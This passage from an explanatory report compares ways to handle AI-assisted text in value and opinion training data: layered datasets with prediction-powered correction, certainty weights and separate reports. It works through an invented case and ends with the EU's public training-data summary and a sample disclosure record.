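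### Three ways to use doubtful text

A developer can keep a strict core and put doubtful text in a labelled outer layer, weight each text by how certain its human origin is, or train and report on each source separately. The table gives the results for the invented case with a 10-point shift.

| Design | Estimated approval (true figure 48%) |
|---|---|
| Strict core only | 60% |
| Core and outer layer, uncorrected | 52% |
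| Core and outer layer, corrected | 48% |
| Weights by certainty | 55% |
| Separate reports | 60% for the core, 40% for the outer layer |

The corrected version relies on the 200 people who gave their own answers before writing. Its formula comes from a method that statisticians call prediction-powered inference:

corrected average = average of all the group's texts + average of (own answer − text) among the people checked

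Here the result for the group is 40% + (30% − 40%) = 30%, which gives 48% for the whole target. The method works even when the texts are badly biased, as long as the people checked are typical of the group.

Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, tested this kind of correction on 83 questions from two American surveys. They predicted people's answers from facts such as age, education and income, and used census data on about three million people as the outer layer. For opinion questions, predictions from the best language model improved the precision of averages as much as 2.8% more interviews would. Models trained on earlier surveys did better, at 7.5%. If the average of the predictions for the whole population is reliable, *n* interviews combined with predictions are as precise as about *n*/(1 − *R*²) interviews alone, where *R*² is the share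 of the variation in answers that the predictions explain.

The gain is also small in the invented case, because one text in five shows the wrong position. The correction reduces the margin of error on the group's figure from 6.4 points, using the 200 answers alone, to about 6.2. The outer layer therefore adds little on a question that the developer has asked directly. It is more useful for questions that nobody asked, but the developer then has to assume that the shift is similar.

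Wei and Zhu also warn that the method does not fix gaps in the core survey. If all 200 people came from the majority, whose writing did not change with AI help, the correction would be zero and the estimate would stay at 52%. The check has to include the group whose text is in doubt, which may mean recruiting through a cooperative or clinic.

A developer who trains a model on both layers also needs to label each text with the layer it came from. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with each page's web address before its text did as well on tests after 60 billion tokens as an ordinarily trained model did after 100 billion. Labels for topic and quality made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that fine-grained quality scores did speed up training. A single label such as "doubtful" may therefore teach a model little, and it would be better to name the site and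 the kind of help the writer had. But both papers measured test performance, so it is untested whether such labels keep machine opinions apart from human ones.

Weighting texts avoids a strict division into a core and an outer layer. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, trained a detector and sampled texts more often if the detector rated them as likely to be human-written, with at most ten copies of each. Over repeated rounds of training on data that was half human-written and half machine-generated, two small models trained this way kept their quality, while those trained on all the text got worse. The models trained with weighting also did better than models trained only on the human text. The team measured prediction, variety and readability, but not opinions.

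For value data, the same weights can penalise a group whose writing resembles a chatbot's. Suppose the detector gives the group's texts a 50% chance of being human and everyone else's 90%. The group's share of the data then falls from 40% to 27%, and the estimate rises from 52% to 55%. When AI help makes a group sound like the majority, reducing its weight makes the average worse. The group would need a weight of 60%, above its 40% share of the target, to give the right answer here, but that weight would be wrong for any question where AI help shifted the group's answers by a different amount. A developer who uses certainty weights should apply them only within each group and keep the group's total share at 40%.

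Some theoretical work on ideal weights is of limited use here because it assumes that developers know which texts are human-written. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) calls this a key limitation of its analysis.

Separate models or reports show how the sources differ. The developer could adapt one copy of a model to the core and another to the outer layer, as in the Wikipedia and Grokipedia experiment, then ask both the same questions. Where they agree, the choice of text probably matters little for that question, though both could share an error. Where they disagree, the gap does not show how much AI help shifted the text. In the invented case, the gap is 20 points because AI help reduced a 30-point difference of opinion by 10. Separate training also leaves less data for each model, and someone still has to decide which answer users see.

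For most value data, the layered design with a correction is the best default, because the developer can remove the outer layer without rebuilding the dataset. Separate reports are safer when nobody has measured the shift. Certainty weights are more useful for deciding which texts a person should check first.

### Publishing the decision

EU law requires a public summary of training data. Models released since 2 August 2025 need one immediately, and older models must have one by 2 August 2027, according to the Spanish government's open-data site, datos.gob.es (2025). The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes its form as a "common minimal baseline". The form covers sources, including synthetic data, and some processing steps, such as the removal of illegal content, but not the share of each group's text that survived.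 The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that developers may add voluntary information, so they could attach a record like the one below for the invented case.

| Entry | Invented case |
|---|---|
| Target | Adults of one country in 2026: 60% write unaided and 40% write with AI help |
| Filters, in order | Language identification; removal of duplicates; detector set to reject AI-assisted text |
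| Retention by group | Unaided writers 6,000 of 6,300 texts (95%); AI-assisted writers 0 of 4,000 (0%); no authors of unknown group |
| Check on doubtful text | 200 AI-assisted writers answered before writing; 30% approved, but 40% of their texts did; shift 10 points, plus or minus 6 |
| Uncovered issues | Strength of feeling among AI-assisted writers (partly answered); exceptions to the policy proposed since the check (unanswered) |
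| Decision on the missing group | Keep its texts in a labelled outer layer with a fixed weight of 40%, because the shift is smaller than the 30-point difference in opinion |
| Decision on the uncovered issues | Interview 400 AI-assisted writers about strength of feeling; add the exceptions to the next survey; make no claim about either until then |
| Estimates of approval | Core only 60%; both layers 52%; corrected 48%, plus or minus about 3 |
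| Next review | After one year, or earlier if the writers' chatbots change |

Wei and Zhu recommend reporting results both with and without the machine predictions, and the record does the same for the outer layer. Readers who distrust AI-assisted text can use the 60% and still see that it omits the other 40% of the target.

In a real dataset, the retention row would need an entry for unknown authors, probably a large one. The developer should also record any gap it decided not to address, and why, since readers can't tell from a blank row whether anyone found the gap. Publishing the exact detector threshold would help people slip machine text into the core, so the developer can give that figure to outside auditors and publish only the retention rates.
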